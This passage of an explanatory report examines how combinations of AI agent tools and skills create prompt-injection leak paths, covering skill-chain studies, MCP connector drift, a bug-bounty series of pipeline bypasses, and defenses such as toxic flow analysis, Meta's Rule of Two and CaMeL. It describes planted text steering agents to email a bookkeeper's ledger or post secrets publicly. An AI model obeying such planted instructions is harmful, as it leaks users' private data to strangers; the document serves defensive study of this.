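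"Clean" means only that a skill passed ClawHub's review. A Cisco scanner labelled at least one skill unsafe in 522 of the 612 chains. It labelled every skill safe in 84 chains (13.7%) and had incomplete labels for the other six. A stricter review would have flagged at least one skill in most chains, but a warning about one skill wouldn't reveal the whole path.

The number 612 also shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how many workable chains exist. Li and colleagues ran a cruder search on just over a thousand popular skills, linking any two with matching risk labels. It produced 829,462 links, and they tested 500 of them at random with the model GLM-5.1. In OpenCode, where the fewest worked, 8 of the 500 did. If the sample is representative, that implies roughly 13,000 workable links, while the main search found only 13 chains among the same skills. The comparison is rough, because several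 links can join the same two skills and the estimate rests on only eight successes. But the main search probably misses many combinations that an attacker could use, and Li and colleagues don't claim to have found them all.

### Possible, installed and executed combinations

A combination is possible if the skills exist and an agent could use them together. It is installed if one agent actually has them, and executed if that agent runs them in the harmful order. The studies cover different stages and also define harm differently:

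| Study | What counts as safe alone | What counts as harm | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Limited functions in a test environment | A harmful change, installation or approval in a simulation | Execution |
| Wang and colleagues, registry count | No match with ten patterns | A match that makes a plausible risk | Possibility |
| Li and colleagues | A "clean" label from ClawHub | The agent runs the last skill after reading planted text | Possibility, then execution in a laboratory |

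These definitions produce very different estimates. Suppose a user installs 20 random skills, which form 190 pairs. If the 4% estimate by Wang and colleagues applies, about eight of those pairs are risky. The 13,598 clean skills form about 92 million pairs. If each of the 612 chains had only two skills, a random set of 20 clean skills would contain one of the chains about once in 800 times. Longer chains would be even rarer. The first estimate includes any plausible risk, and the second includes only chains that passed a demanding search, so neither is the probability of losing data.

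Xie and colleagues write the risk of a path as r = a × q, where a is the probability that the agent follows the path and q is the probability that harm results if it does. An estimate of the risk to a typical user would also need to be multiplied by the share of users who have all the skills on that path. None of the three studies measures that share, because the researchers chose which skills each test agent had.

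The closest evidence is a set of registry install counts that Wang and colleagues report. One popular notes skill had 1,302 recorded installations. Another 62 skills, each of which would complete the dropper pattern when combined with the notes skill, had 706 in total. These counts allow at most 706 installed pairs, even if everyone who installed one of the 62 also had the notes skill. The registry also recorded 116,214 downloads of the 62 skills, so its installation count may miss some users.

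Dangerous combinations seem to be rarer among well-known skills, at least by strict definitions. Gandhi and colleagues examined 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. They found only two dangerous combinations and confirmed both with demonstration attacks. One linked a skill that retrieves conversation history to a skill that posts on Slack, and the other could disclose an access token through a feed monitor and a login-diagnostic skill. They also confirmed 53 problems within individual skills in the same collection, so reviewing skills one at a time still catches most of the problems this kind of search finds.

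### Attacks and ordinary use

The 79.2% figure applies only if an attacker can plant text where the first skill will read it, and Gandhi and colleagues assume the same. The trust-transfer test applies only if someone has published a harmful skill. Other researchers have deliberately built chains of skills that pass review individually.

Planted text doesn't always work. In another set of trials, Wang and colleagues described pairs of capabilities to three Claude models. Injected instructions produced no forbidden tool calls in 27 attempts, though direct and indirect requests from the user produced some. Both teams tested Sonnet 4.6, so the choice of model can't fully explain the gap between 0% and 79.2%. Li and colleagues tested only chains that their search had judged workable, and they used real skills instead of short descriptions, which probably made their attacks more effective.

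The capability-flow test under neutral wording is the best evidence that skills can cause harm in ordinary use. It involved no planted instruction, and seven of the nine models did more harm with both skills than with the second alone. Authorization confusion doesn't need planted text either, though the evidence that a second skill causes it is weak. Both tests used simulated systems, and the researchers decided in advance which outcomes counted as harmful. A real user might have wanted some of those changes.

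Accidental harm also differs from a leak path because no stranger chose who receives the data. In the bookkeeper's example, the agent gives an accountant she hired access to the payroll file. He may never look at it, and she may not learn that he has access unless she checks the sharing settings.

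## Why no single vendor sees the full configuration

To spot a dangerous combination, somebody has to know every tool an agent has and what each one can reach. Each of the three vendors whose tools leaked the bookkeeper's ledger saw at most what its own tool did. The web reader's vendor handled a request for a page on an accountancy blog. The file reader runs on the bookkeeper's own computer, so its vendor may have received nothing. The mail sender's vendor handled a message from a logged-in customer with permission to send it. Even an employee who read that message couldn't have known that the bookkeeper had only asked about a deadline.

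### How MCP keeps vendors apart

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates servers by design. Servers aren't meant to read the whole conversation or see into one another, and the July 2026 version of the protocol makes the host application responsible for enforcing the user's consent and controlling whatever passes between servers.

This protects the user's privacy, since the web reader's vendor has no reason to know that the bookkeeper keeps payslips on her computer. Anthropic and OpenAI both run directories where users find connectors, and both add privacy rules of their own. In its directory policy, Anthropic (2026) bars listed software from extracting data from Claude's memory, chat history or uploaded files. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid a tool server to reconstruct the chat log. (OpenAI now uses "plugin" for a package that can contain a connection to a tool server, skills, or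 both.)

The same separation keeps vendors from seeing which tools a customer has combined. The vendor of a mail-sending tool might want to warn customers whose agents also read web pages and private files, but MCP gives it no way to identify them. Asking the model to list the user's other tools would probably break the directories' rules against collecting more data than a task needs. A hostile vendor can ignore these rules and request the conversation through its server's tool description, as in the attack that Trail of Bits described.

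### What each party can see

The table gives the usual position. A particular product or contract may give a party more or less access.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Connector vendor | Calls to its own remote server, with their inputs and results | The conversation, the user's other tools, the reason for a call |
| Connector directory | The definition of each listed tool, and a test account | The code on a remote server, the combination each user installs |
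| Model developer | The text that the host application sends to the model | Tools and data that never enter that text |
| Host application | The connected tools, their calls and results, the user's approvals | How sensitive the data is, what happens behind a connector, what other agents and local programs do |
| Company administrator | The connectors approved for the organization, and their settings | Servers and accounts that employees set up privately |
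| User | Her own tools, the importance of her files, approval requests | Most tool descriptions, changes on a vendor's server |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops models, runs ChatGPT and reviews the plugins in its directory, and Anthropic does the same for Claude. Anthropic also logs the inputs and results of tool calls and stores the login tokens for remote connectors. The host application needs a list of the tools to route calls, so if a user has only directory connectors, the company that runs the host could work out most of C(K). With Cursor, the information is more scattered, because users can add servers from anywhere and the models often come from other developers.

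An administrator's list also has gaps, because employees can connect tools where the administrator can't see them. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic, an owner adds a connector for the organization, and each member then connects with their own account. But an employee might also connect a company service to a Claude account outside the organization. Owners on Enterprise plans can block such connections for services on the company's verified domains, but this doesn't cover a server that an employee runs on a laptop with another host application.

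### What a list of tools leaves out

Even a complete list of tools doesn't show how sensitive their data is. MCP lets vendors attach optional labels called annotations to a tool. OpenAI requires three of them, for whether a tool only reads, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it deals with an open-ended outside world. Under OpenAI's definitions, the bookkeeper's tools would get these labels:

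| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `read_file` | Yes | No | No |
| `send_email` | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these labels covers private data (P). `read_file`, which opens payslips, gets the same labels as a tool that looks up words in a built-in dictionary. The open-world label covers both untrusted content (U) and sending data out (S), so it doesn't distinguish a tool that brings in a stranger's text from one that writes to a stranger. Employees of GitHub and OpenAI have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, but their proposal has draft status in the Model Context Protocol.

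The vendor also writes its own tools' annotations, and a dishonest vendor can mislabel a tool. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote that no host application showed annotations in its approval prompts. Some products do use them to decide whether to ask for approval. In Claude, according to Anthropic, read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always require it. The bookkeeper's agent could therefore read the comment and the ledger without asking for her approval.

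A "read-only" tool can still leak data. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* points out that a search tool sends its query to the service it searches. If the model puts private text in the query, whoever runs that service can read it in the server's log.

A connector can also pass data to AI services that don't appear in the host application's list. For *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 had at least one tool highly likely to call another AI service. Those connectors had 386 such tools, about 5% of the directory's 7,517. These figures are estimates because PromptArmor assessed what the tools probably do and doesn't report observing their traffic.

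Zoom's connector has five tools, one of which searches meetings. According to PromptArmor, Zoom may send a query from that tool to any of twelve AI subcontractors and use any of ten model families to answer it. The host application records one call to Zoom and one result. A company that had approved both Claude and Zoom might not have approved Zoom's subcontractors or the countries where they process data.

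Sending data to a subcontractor isn't a leak path in itself, because the vendor, not a stranger, chose the recipient. But the second model may also read untrusted text. If a customer's document contains planted instructions and the agent asks Box's AI tool about it, Box's model could follow them, and Claude would receive only the answer. PromptArmor doesn't demonstrate such an attack, but its Glean example raises a simpler problem. One entry in the host application's list can stand for many sources, some private and some open to outsiders, because Glean searches everything a company has connected to it.

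Other programs can change what a tool supplies without changing the list. Suppose the bookkeeper sets her ordinary mail program to save clients' attachments in the folder with the ledgers. Clients can now put text in front of her agent through `read_file`, which used to supply only P and now also supplies U. Nothing would alert the host application or the file reader's vendor to the change.

### Connectors that change after approval

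Even an accurate review can go out of date because of connector drift, which is a change in a connector's tools, permissions or instructions after someone has approved it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked connectors in the two directories from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed. Vendors added 1,686 tools to existing connectors and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Twenty-one connectors that had been entirely read-only gained tools that can create, edit or delete content, including some that can communicate with outsiders.

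Dropbox changed in several ways at once:

| Dropbox connector | First day | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds instructions to the model's context | No | Yes |

Six weeks after its first version, the connector offered three times as many tools as an administrator who approved that version had reviewed. The new instructions matter too, because they can affect how the agent uses its other tools. PromptArmor quotes instructions from another connector, Aleph, that tell the agent to submit feedback when "a tool" returns wrong or incomplete results. The quoted wording doesn't limit this to Aleph's own tools, so an agent could include another vendor's data in its feedback, even though Aleph presumably only wanted bug reports.

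Most changes probably don't affect whether a leak path exists, since a vendor can reword a description without giving the tool a new capability. PromptArmor doesn't count the connectors that gained U, P or S. Its closest figure is the 21 that gained write access, which make up less than 1% of the total. But a large connector that was never read-only can also gain a missing capability. Google Drive, for example, added a tool for sharing files, which supplies S because it changes who may see private data.

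The 37% figure is hard to interpret as a rate. The two directories together grew from 1,442 connectors to 2,468 during the study, so the 2,517 probably include many that arrived partway through and had less time to change. The rate for connectors present from the start could be higher. The average of one change every nine minutes is even less useful to an administrator. That is roughly 6,700 changes in six weeks, and 18 vendors made 1,898 of them. Zscaler added 122 tools on one day in June.

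### Independent measurements of drift

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connector changes, so it benefits if customers find these numbers alarming. Independent researchers also find a lot of drift, but they have mostly studied the official MCP registry, a public catalog of tool servers with far more entries than the two directories.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the published versions of servers from September 2025 to August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while, for example, its description or destination changed. The other 12,743 servers had only one version, so they could not show a change. Including them lowers the share that changed to about 21%.

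Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found slower change. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and 16.3% within 60. Among servers observed over at least ten intervals, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. Because the same servers kept changing, compounding the daily rate of change would have predicted a 30-day share of 35.8%, three times what was measured. For the same reason, the "every nine minutes" figure is a poor guide to how soon any particular connector will change.

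Neither study could observe changes to a server's tools, which matter most here. The registry stores a description of each server of up to 100 characters, but not its tool definitions, so a server could add a tool that sends email without changing its entry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined the tools themselves and found that vendors had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%. The comparison doesn't cover a fixed period, so it doesn't give a monthly rate.

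The slower rate in the registry may be due to what it records, or to its many small, inactive projects. PromptArmor followed directories in which commercial vendors were rapidly adding features. The independent figures make PromptArmor's general finding credible, but they don't confirm its counts for ChatGPT and Claude.

### Why a change may not prompt a new review

A server can notify the host application that its list of tools has changed. But *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that MCP does not require the user's approval for a changed definition. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all host applications enable new tools as servers add them. If a vendor adds a tool for deleting repositories, the agent gets it without the user's knowledge or approval.

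Anthropic lets developers add, change or remove the tools of a server listed in its directory without resubmitting the server. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also stated that there was "no scheduled re-review", but the current instructions don't include that phrase. Anthropic's directory policy promises ongoing reviews but gives no schedule.

OpenAI checks more often, scanning published servers every day, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. PromptArmor's guide to connector risks describes a setting that lets a ChatGPT administrator leave all newly added actions off even after they pass, or allow only read-only ones.

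These scans compare tool definitions, not the code behind them. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* explain that OpenAI keeps a copy of a tool's definition but not of the server's code, and that calls go to the vendor's live server. A vendor can therefore change what a tool does without changing its definition.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a tool call whose effect depends on the version of GitHub's server. If a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. If the server went back to version 1.3 after the agent had prepared its call, the agent could publish code that the user expected to keep private. GitHub changed the tool's definition between these versions, so a scan that compares definitions could have caught the difference. According to the paper, such a scan can't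 catch a change in behavior when the definition stays the same.

Some older safeguards still limit drift. A login token carries only the permissions the user granted, so a new tool that needs wider access should fail until the user approves it. But many new tools may not need wider access. PromptArmor counted 1,686 new tools and 86 newly requested permission scopes, 57 of them from Slack, Brex and Dropbox.

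The directories also make it harder to redirect an approved connector to another machine. Kraishan found 370 registry servers that had kept their names but moved their remote addresses to different hosts. Some of these moves were probably routine hosting changes, but a hostile vendor could do the same. OpenAI requires a new plugin when the host changes. In Claude, existing connections keep using the address the user installed, even if the directory listing changes.

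### Reviews that judge one connector at a time

The directories' reviews focus on single connectors. Anthropic scans each new submission automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. It may later select useful connectors for a closer review, in which reviewers test how each tool works. Connectors that pass get a "Verified" label. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* described these connectors as reviewed "for quality and security". Anthropic now says that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the tools can change after review.

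OpenAI asks developers for five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline to act. It also requires each tool to operate independently, and its later scans can pass or hold each tool separately. In OpenAI's example, a vendor adds a tool for creating notes and changes one for searching them, and the new tool can go live while the changed one waits. OpenAI can therefore hold back a suspicious change without blocking the rest, but a pass doesn't mean anyone has judged what the tools can do together.

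Both directories prohibit tool descriptions that interfere with how the model uses other vendors' tools, which would cover the fake instruction to send all email through an attacker's address. But these rules address deliberate interference, and neither company's published criteria require testing a connector alongside other vendors' connectors.

In one of PromptArmor's examples, an agent can read a company's internal articles in Confluence and read and answer customers' tickets in Zendesk. A customer plants instructions in a ticket, and the agent copies a confidential article into its reply. Confluence supplies P, and Zendesk supplies U and S. Each connector could have correct labels, work in every test, and have an accurate description that doesn't mention the other.

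Banning a capability outright also keeps it out of combinations of listed connectors. Neither directory normally accepts software that transfers money, so a user can't get that capability by combining connectors they list, though she could still get it from a server she adds herself.

### Bug bounties and safe decisions that leak together

Companies' programs that pay outside researchers to report security flaws have a similar limitation. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported on tests by Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security. He examined coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in setups the companies ship by default or recommend.

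In the attack that the article describes, a stranger submits a change to a software project and puts a bug report in the change's description. An agent reads the report and takes commands from it. An automatic check approves the commands because they look safe, and the agent then posts their output in the public discussion by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged says of the approval and the publication. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets in this kind of attack.

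Meged reported several such findings to Anthropic, which paid for them and fixed each hole. He says each fix showed him where the new boundary lay and so where to look next. By the last round, he could recover secrets without connecting to an outside server or leaving a log entry. He argues that paying for each bypass separately makes the problem look closed when the underlying weakness remains, though he doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith. He prefers Google's response, titled "Update to the Trust Model", because it treats the problem as structural.

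The article relies on Meged's own account, and his employer builds agents for automated security testing. His cases also involve several steps in one company's pipeline, not connectors from different vendors. They are easier to defend against because Anthropic controlled both the approval and the publication and could examine the whole sequence. Someone who discovered the bookkeeper's leak would have to choose whether to report it to one of three tool vendors or to the maker of the host application, and each vendor could truthfully answer that its tool works as documented. When LayerX reported its calendar attack, which also depended on two separate tools, Anthropic made no changes.

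## Detecting and breaking a dangerous combination

The host application has a list of the agent's tools, so each time the user adds a tool, it can check whether that tool and the others together create a leak path. It doesn't need to know anything about the stranger or his comment to do this.

### Checking a tool at installation

Wang and colleagues propose such a check for skills, using the eight capabilities and ten forbidden patterns from their registry count. Its first mode gives a verdict on the whole set:

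1. Combine the capabilities of everything already installed.
2. Add the capabilities of the new skill.
3. List the forbidden patterns that the enlarged set matches and the old set didn't.
4. Block the installation if the list includes a pattern rated critical. Warn the user if it includes only less severe patterns, and allow the installation if it is empty.

The second mode collects evidence for a person to judge:

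1. Pair the new skill with each installed skill in turn.
2. Find the forbidden patterns that the pair matches but neither skill matches alone.
3. Report the two skills, the pattern, the capabilities each skill contributes, and the text or code behind those labels.

Either mode takes less than a millisecond per installation, so speed isn't an obstacle.

The same procedure would work on the bookkeeper's tools. Her web reader makes network requests, so it would probably get the label for sending data over the network. When she adds the file reader, the set matches the data-theft pattern (reading files and sending data). Wang and colleagues rate that pattern high but not critical, so she gets a warning. If she accepts it and later installs the mail sender, the first mode allows the installation without another warning because her set already matched the pattern, even though the mail sender is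 the tool that allows the ledger to leak. The second mode would still report that the mail sender and the file reader form a new dangerous pair.

A host application should therefore run both modes, but the second can also miss a dangerous combination. A company might find the data-theft pattern too broad and forbid only the full set of untrusted content (U), private data (P) and a way to send data out (S). The second mode would then report nothing about the bookkeeper's tools, because no two of them supply all three. The first mode would still flag the mail sender.

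Wang and colleagues claim completeness only for their ten patterns, and only if the capability labels are correct.

### Toxic flow analysis

A union of capabilities shows that a leak path exists without showing which calls make it up. Toxic flow analysis, which Invariant Labs (2025) introduced after its attack on GitHub's server, looks for the calls themselves. Snyk Labs' *Toxic Flow Analysis* describes two main steps, building a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools and then finding and scoring the dangerous ones. (Invariant Labs is now part of the security company Snyk.) Both steps depend on labels for the tools, so in practice there are three things to do:

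1. **Label the tools.** Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* uses the labels "untrusted content", "private data", "public sink" and "destructive". A public sink is a tool that can get information to the attacker, including by making it public. The first three labels match U, P and S.
2. **Build the graph.** For the bookkeeper, one path runs from `fetch_page` to `read_file` to `send_email`.
3. **Score the paths.** A path that joins untrusted content, private data and a public sink is a data leak flow. A path from untrusted content to a destructive tool, such as one that deletes files or sends money, is a destructive flow.

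Invariant Labs argues that securing an agent means considering every possible subset of its tools. The labels make this possible without testing each subset. The analysis can also use records of what an agent did in production, which could help separate the paths the agent takes from those that are only theoretically possible. The announcement doesn't explain how the scores are calculated.

According to Snyk, the scanner that performs this analysis has to start the servers on the user's computer to read their tool descriptions, so scanning the hostile calculator would mean running it. The scanner first shows the command and asks for consent, and Snyk recommends using a sandbox (an isolated environment) for servers the user doesn't trust. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk, but not the contents of tool calls. It finds tools through configuration files on the computer,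 so it may miss connectors that exist only in an online account.

Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's technology review, calls the method a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths in agents and gives it a cautious rating of "Assess".

### Checking whether data can pass between skills

If a graph connects every tool that produces text to every tool that accepts text, it will contain many paths that no agent can follow. Li and colleagues add a connection between two skills only if four conditions hold:

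- The second skill can use the type of data that the first produces.
- The agent can see the first skill's output. A log that the skill keeps to itself doesn't count.
- The agent can supply the second skill's input. An input that needs a login token the agent doesn't have fails this condition.
- The skills' own files contain evidence for the second and third conditions.

The program then searches the graph under four policies, which cover data theft, prompt injection, running code and planting false information in memory. Each policy names a kind of source, a forbidden destination, and what would make a path between them safe, such as removing the secret or getting explicit authorization.

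On the bookkeeper's tools, the data-theft search would start at the ledger that `read_file` returns. The ledger is text that the agent can see and put in the body of a message, so the graph connects `read_file` to `send_email`. If `send_email` needs no authorization, the search reports a violation. If it needs authorization, the search treats that path as safe, even though the bookkeeper might approve the email without reading it.

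Before reporting a chain, the program replays an artificial marker along it to check that nothing in the graph blocks the data. A language model then judges whether some plausible task would link the steps.

These filters remove most of the false alarms. Under the model GLM-5.1, 85.6% of the attacks on the 612 reported chains succeeded, averaged over three agent frameworks. For a cruder method that only matched risk tags, 16.5% of a random sample succeeded. The tag method ran only on the 1,062 popular skills, so the two methods covered different collections, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

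The filters also discard real attacks. Li and colleagues dropped two of the four conditions, one at a time, and searched the popular skills again. With all four conditions, the search had found 13 chains. Without the requirement that the agent can see the output, it found 126, and attacks on them succeeded 40% of the time. That is about 50 working chains per framework, compared with at most 13 before, although the researchers present the lower success rate as evidence that the condition is indispensable. Without the requirement that the agent can supply the input, the search found 103 chains, of which about 34 worked. Some summaries of what each skill does may be wrong, causing the program to rule out transfers the agent can make.

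The full method took 98 seconds on the popular skills, not counting the time to summarize each skill or run the final audit. Tag matching took about three seconds. The full method doesn't track data that moves through shared files or settings without passing through the agent.

### Why MCP's annotations are only hints

All of these methods fail if a label is missing. If nobody records that `read_file` exposes private data, the bookkeeper's set appears to lack P and passes every check. A label that was right at installation can also go out of date through connector drift.

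Vendors supply annotations with their Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, and these could serve as labels, but the standard requires host applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a host application could use a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought it should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. In the end, the standard called every annotation a hint and let each product decide how much weight to give it.

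A host application risks little by believing an unknown vendor that marks its tool as destructive. Believing a read-only label is riskier, because if the application skips the approval prompt and the vendor lied, the user could lose her files.

Vendors can also leave annotations out, and many do. The standard's defaults then assume that the tool can change things, destroy things and reach the outside world. A host application that strictly followed these defaults would treat an unlabelled calculator as dangerous. Some products are less strict, which spares users false alarms but also removes a warning about real dangers.

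The maintainers suggest using annotations as one input to a rule, such as blocking open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. This rule would prevent the bookkeeper's leak by blocking `send_email` once the agent had read the ledger. But it would also prevent her from emailing a client the amount due, the task she installed the mail sender for. The host application would also need another way to identify that `read_file` exposes private data, since no current annotation records it.

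*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg that needs only two labels. Kellogg marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, meaning one an attacker shouldn't be able to trigger. An agent should avoid mixing the colors. The web reader is red and the mail sender is blue, so the agent shouldn't have both, even if it has no access to client files. This is stricter than preventing data theft requires, but it also covers other harms, such as a stranger getting the agent to send fraudulent messages from her account. Kellogg calls the labelling "the chore" because somebody still has to do it for every tool and data source.

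### Alarms on almost every useful set

An agent that can read a user's files and write to her clients is useful for office work, but the same two abilities let it leak the files. A checker that forbids this combination will therefore warn most people who want an agent to do such work.

In the earlier example of a user with 20 random skills, about eight of the 190 pairs would pose a plausible risk. At the raw rate that Wang and colleagues measured, the second mode would flag about 42 pairs, and the user has no quick way to tell which eight matter.

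Even if only matches with the five patterns rated critical were blocked, roughly three in four blocks would be unjustified. The human auditor upheld 15 of 100 sampled matches with these patterns, or about 24% when weighted by how often each pattern occurs.

Tag matching is worse. It produced about one and a half links for every possible pair of popular skills, which is too many for anyone to use when deciding what to install.

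Whether an alarm is false also depends on the host application. Li and colleagues tested 500 random links with one model, and attacks worked on 8 in OpenCode, 35 in OpenClaw and 204 in Hermes. An OpenCode user could reasonably dismiss most of these warnings, but dismissing them in Hermes would be a serious risk. Calibrating a checker for each host application would therefore be better than publishing one list of forbidden pairs for all of them.

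### Removing one capability

The most dependable response to an alarm is to take away U, P or S. The bookkeeper can do this in several ways, each with a different cost:

| Change | What the stranger's comment could still do | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the web reader | Nothing, unless it arrives by another route | Looking up deadlines and tax rates |
| Remove the file reader | Get the agent to send whatever she typed in the conversation | Using last year's figures without finding them herself |
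| Remove the mail sender | Make the answer wrong | Automatic payment reminders |
| Limit the mail sender to approved addresses | Get the agent to email the wrong approved person | Writing to a new client without adding the address first |

The last change inconveniences her the least, but it only works if the attacker isn't on the approved list. A dishonest client could plant instructions that get the agent to send him another client's ledger. To prevent that, the mail sender would need a rule about which documents each client may receive.

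Removing a capability also means disabling any of the host application's own tools that provide it. If the host can already search the web, uninstalling `fetch_page` accomplishes little. Few users may be willing to give up a capability. According to the MCP maintainers, about 17% of users of GitHub's server turn on its read-only mode.

She could keep all three tools by splitting them between two agents. One would have only the web reader, and the other would have the file reader and mail sender. She would read the deadline in the first conversation and type the date into the second. The separation works only if the stranger's text stays in the first conversation. If she pastes the whole page into the second, or the host application automatically sends it the first agent's full answer, the comment can reach the agent that can read her files and send mail. Passing only a date leaves little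 room for an instruction, though the date could still be wrong.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the removal of a capability into a design rule. Until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
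- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's three properties are broader than U, P and S. An agent that reads strangers' text and can shut down a company's servers has all three even if it can't send data to anyone. If a task requires all three in a single session, Meta says the agent shouldn't operate autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person's approval, or another reliable way to validate what it does.

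Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. An assistant with B and C can process messages only from trusted senders. One with A and C has no sensitive data, for example because it works in a test environment. One with A and B can write only to trusted recipients, or needs a person to check each draft. To keep A and B, the bookkeeper would have to approve every reminder or limit where reminders can go.

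The rule applies to a session, so an agent can change configuration partway through. Meta's example is an agent that starts with web access and later opens internal systems, with outside communication switched off for the rest of the session. The bookkeeper's agent could look up the deadline, lose its network and mail tools, and then read the ledger. The comment would still be in the model's context and might distort a summary of the ledger, but the agent couldn't send the ledger's contents out. She would need a new session to send a reminder.

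Meta also describes a travel assistant that may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources. That restriction would exclude the ready-made addresses that the attacker's email supplied in Radware's attack on ChatGPT. OpenAI's rule at the time allowed them.

Meta lists several limits of the rule. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and some useful agents run in the background, so asking a person for approval is impractical. The rule also isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes or less serious effects of prompt injection, such as a misleading answer.

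### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting in ChatGPT that mainly restricts S. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as disabling certain tools deterministically, which means that the protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists the main restrictions:

- Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages.
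- Deep research and agent mode are off.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, though it can still use files that the user uploads.
- Users can't give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

When the model browses stored copies of web pages, no live requests leave OpenAI's network, which should also stop an attacker from receiving data through a series of web addresses. The planted comment can still reach the model if the stored copy contains it.

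Lockdown Mode treats connected apps differently depending on the account. On personal accounts and business accounts that customers set up themselves, it blocks actions that write data and live access to outside services when these conflict with its protections. If the bookkeeper used equivalent apps in ChatGPT on such an account, she would probably lose her mail sender. She might also get an outdated answer about the deadline, because a stored page may predate the change she is asking about.

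In workspaces that a company manages, the administrator decides which apps and actions stay available in Lockdown Mode. If the administrator allows a file app and an app that can email anyone, the agent still has U through stored web pages, P through the files and S through the mail. OpenAI advises against enabling write actions unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result, which would rule out an app that can email anyone.

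Users of personal accounts can turn the setting off for a single chat. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that data could still leak through enabled apps, new techniques or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

### Approval prompts

A user who keeps all three capabilities can still ask to approve each call, which gives the bookkeeper two chances to notice the basic attack.

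The prompts are harder to use on an ordinary day. If she sends 40 payment reminders at the end of the month and each requires a file and an email, she gets 80 requests, and one bad address among them would be easy to miss. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that permission prompts are prone to alert fatigue and rely on the user understanding the effects of what she approves. They don't measure either problem. Zhao and colleagues cite usage statistics showing that more experienced users are more likely to run everything automatically. Fatigue could explain this, but so could greater trust in the agent.

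The MCP maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while companies want richer annotations. A host application could reduce the number of confirmations by asking only when a call is risky given what has already happened. The maintainers quote a proposal to treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and then to block, or ask about, any action that could send data out. On a day when the bookkeeper only sends reminders, the application would not ask her to confirm any of them. If she looked up a tax rate first, it would ask her to confirm every reminder after that, unless she started a new session.

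### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control extends the idea of a tainted session. The host application marks data by its origin (whether a stranger could have written it) and its secrecy (who may receive it). When the agent combines data, the result keeps the more restrictive mark for both origin and secrecy. Before each call, ordinary code compares the marks with a policy, so a cleverly worded instruction can't bypass the check.

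Suppose the policy blocks outgoing messages whenever the conversation contains both strangers' text and client data. The labels in the bookkeeper's conversation would change like this:

| Event | Strangers' text present? | Client data present? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks about the deadline | No | No | |
| `fetch_page` returns the blog and its comments | Yes | No | Allowed |
| `read_file` returns the ledger | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
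| The model calls `send_email` with the stranger's address | Yes | Yes | Blocked |

The policy would also block the email if the ledger had entered the conversation before the comment.

The policy also blocks harmless messages. If she next asks the agent to send the client a reminder with the amount due, the conversation carries the same two marks and the call fails. More precise systems avoid this by marking individual values.

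*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks the policy before each tool call. For the deadline question, the program would fetch the page, have the second model extract a date, and show the date to the bookkeeper. The program contains no call to `send_email`, so the comment can't redirect or add one, but it can still make the second model extract the wrong date.

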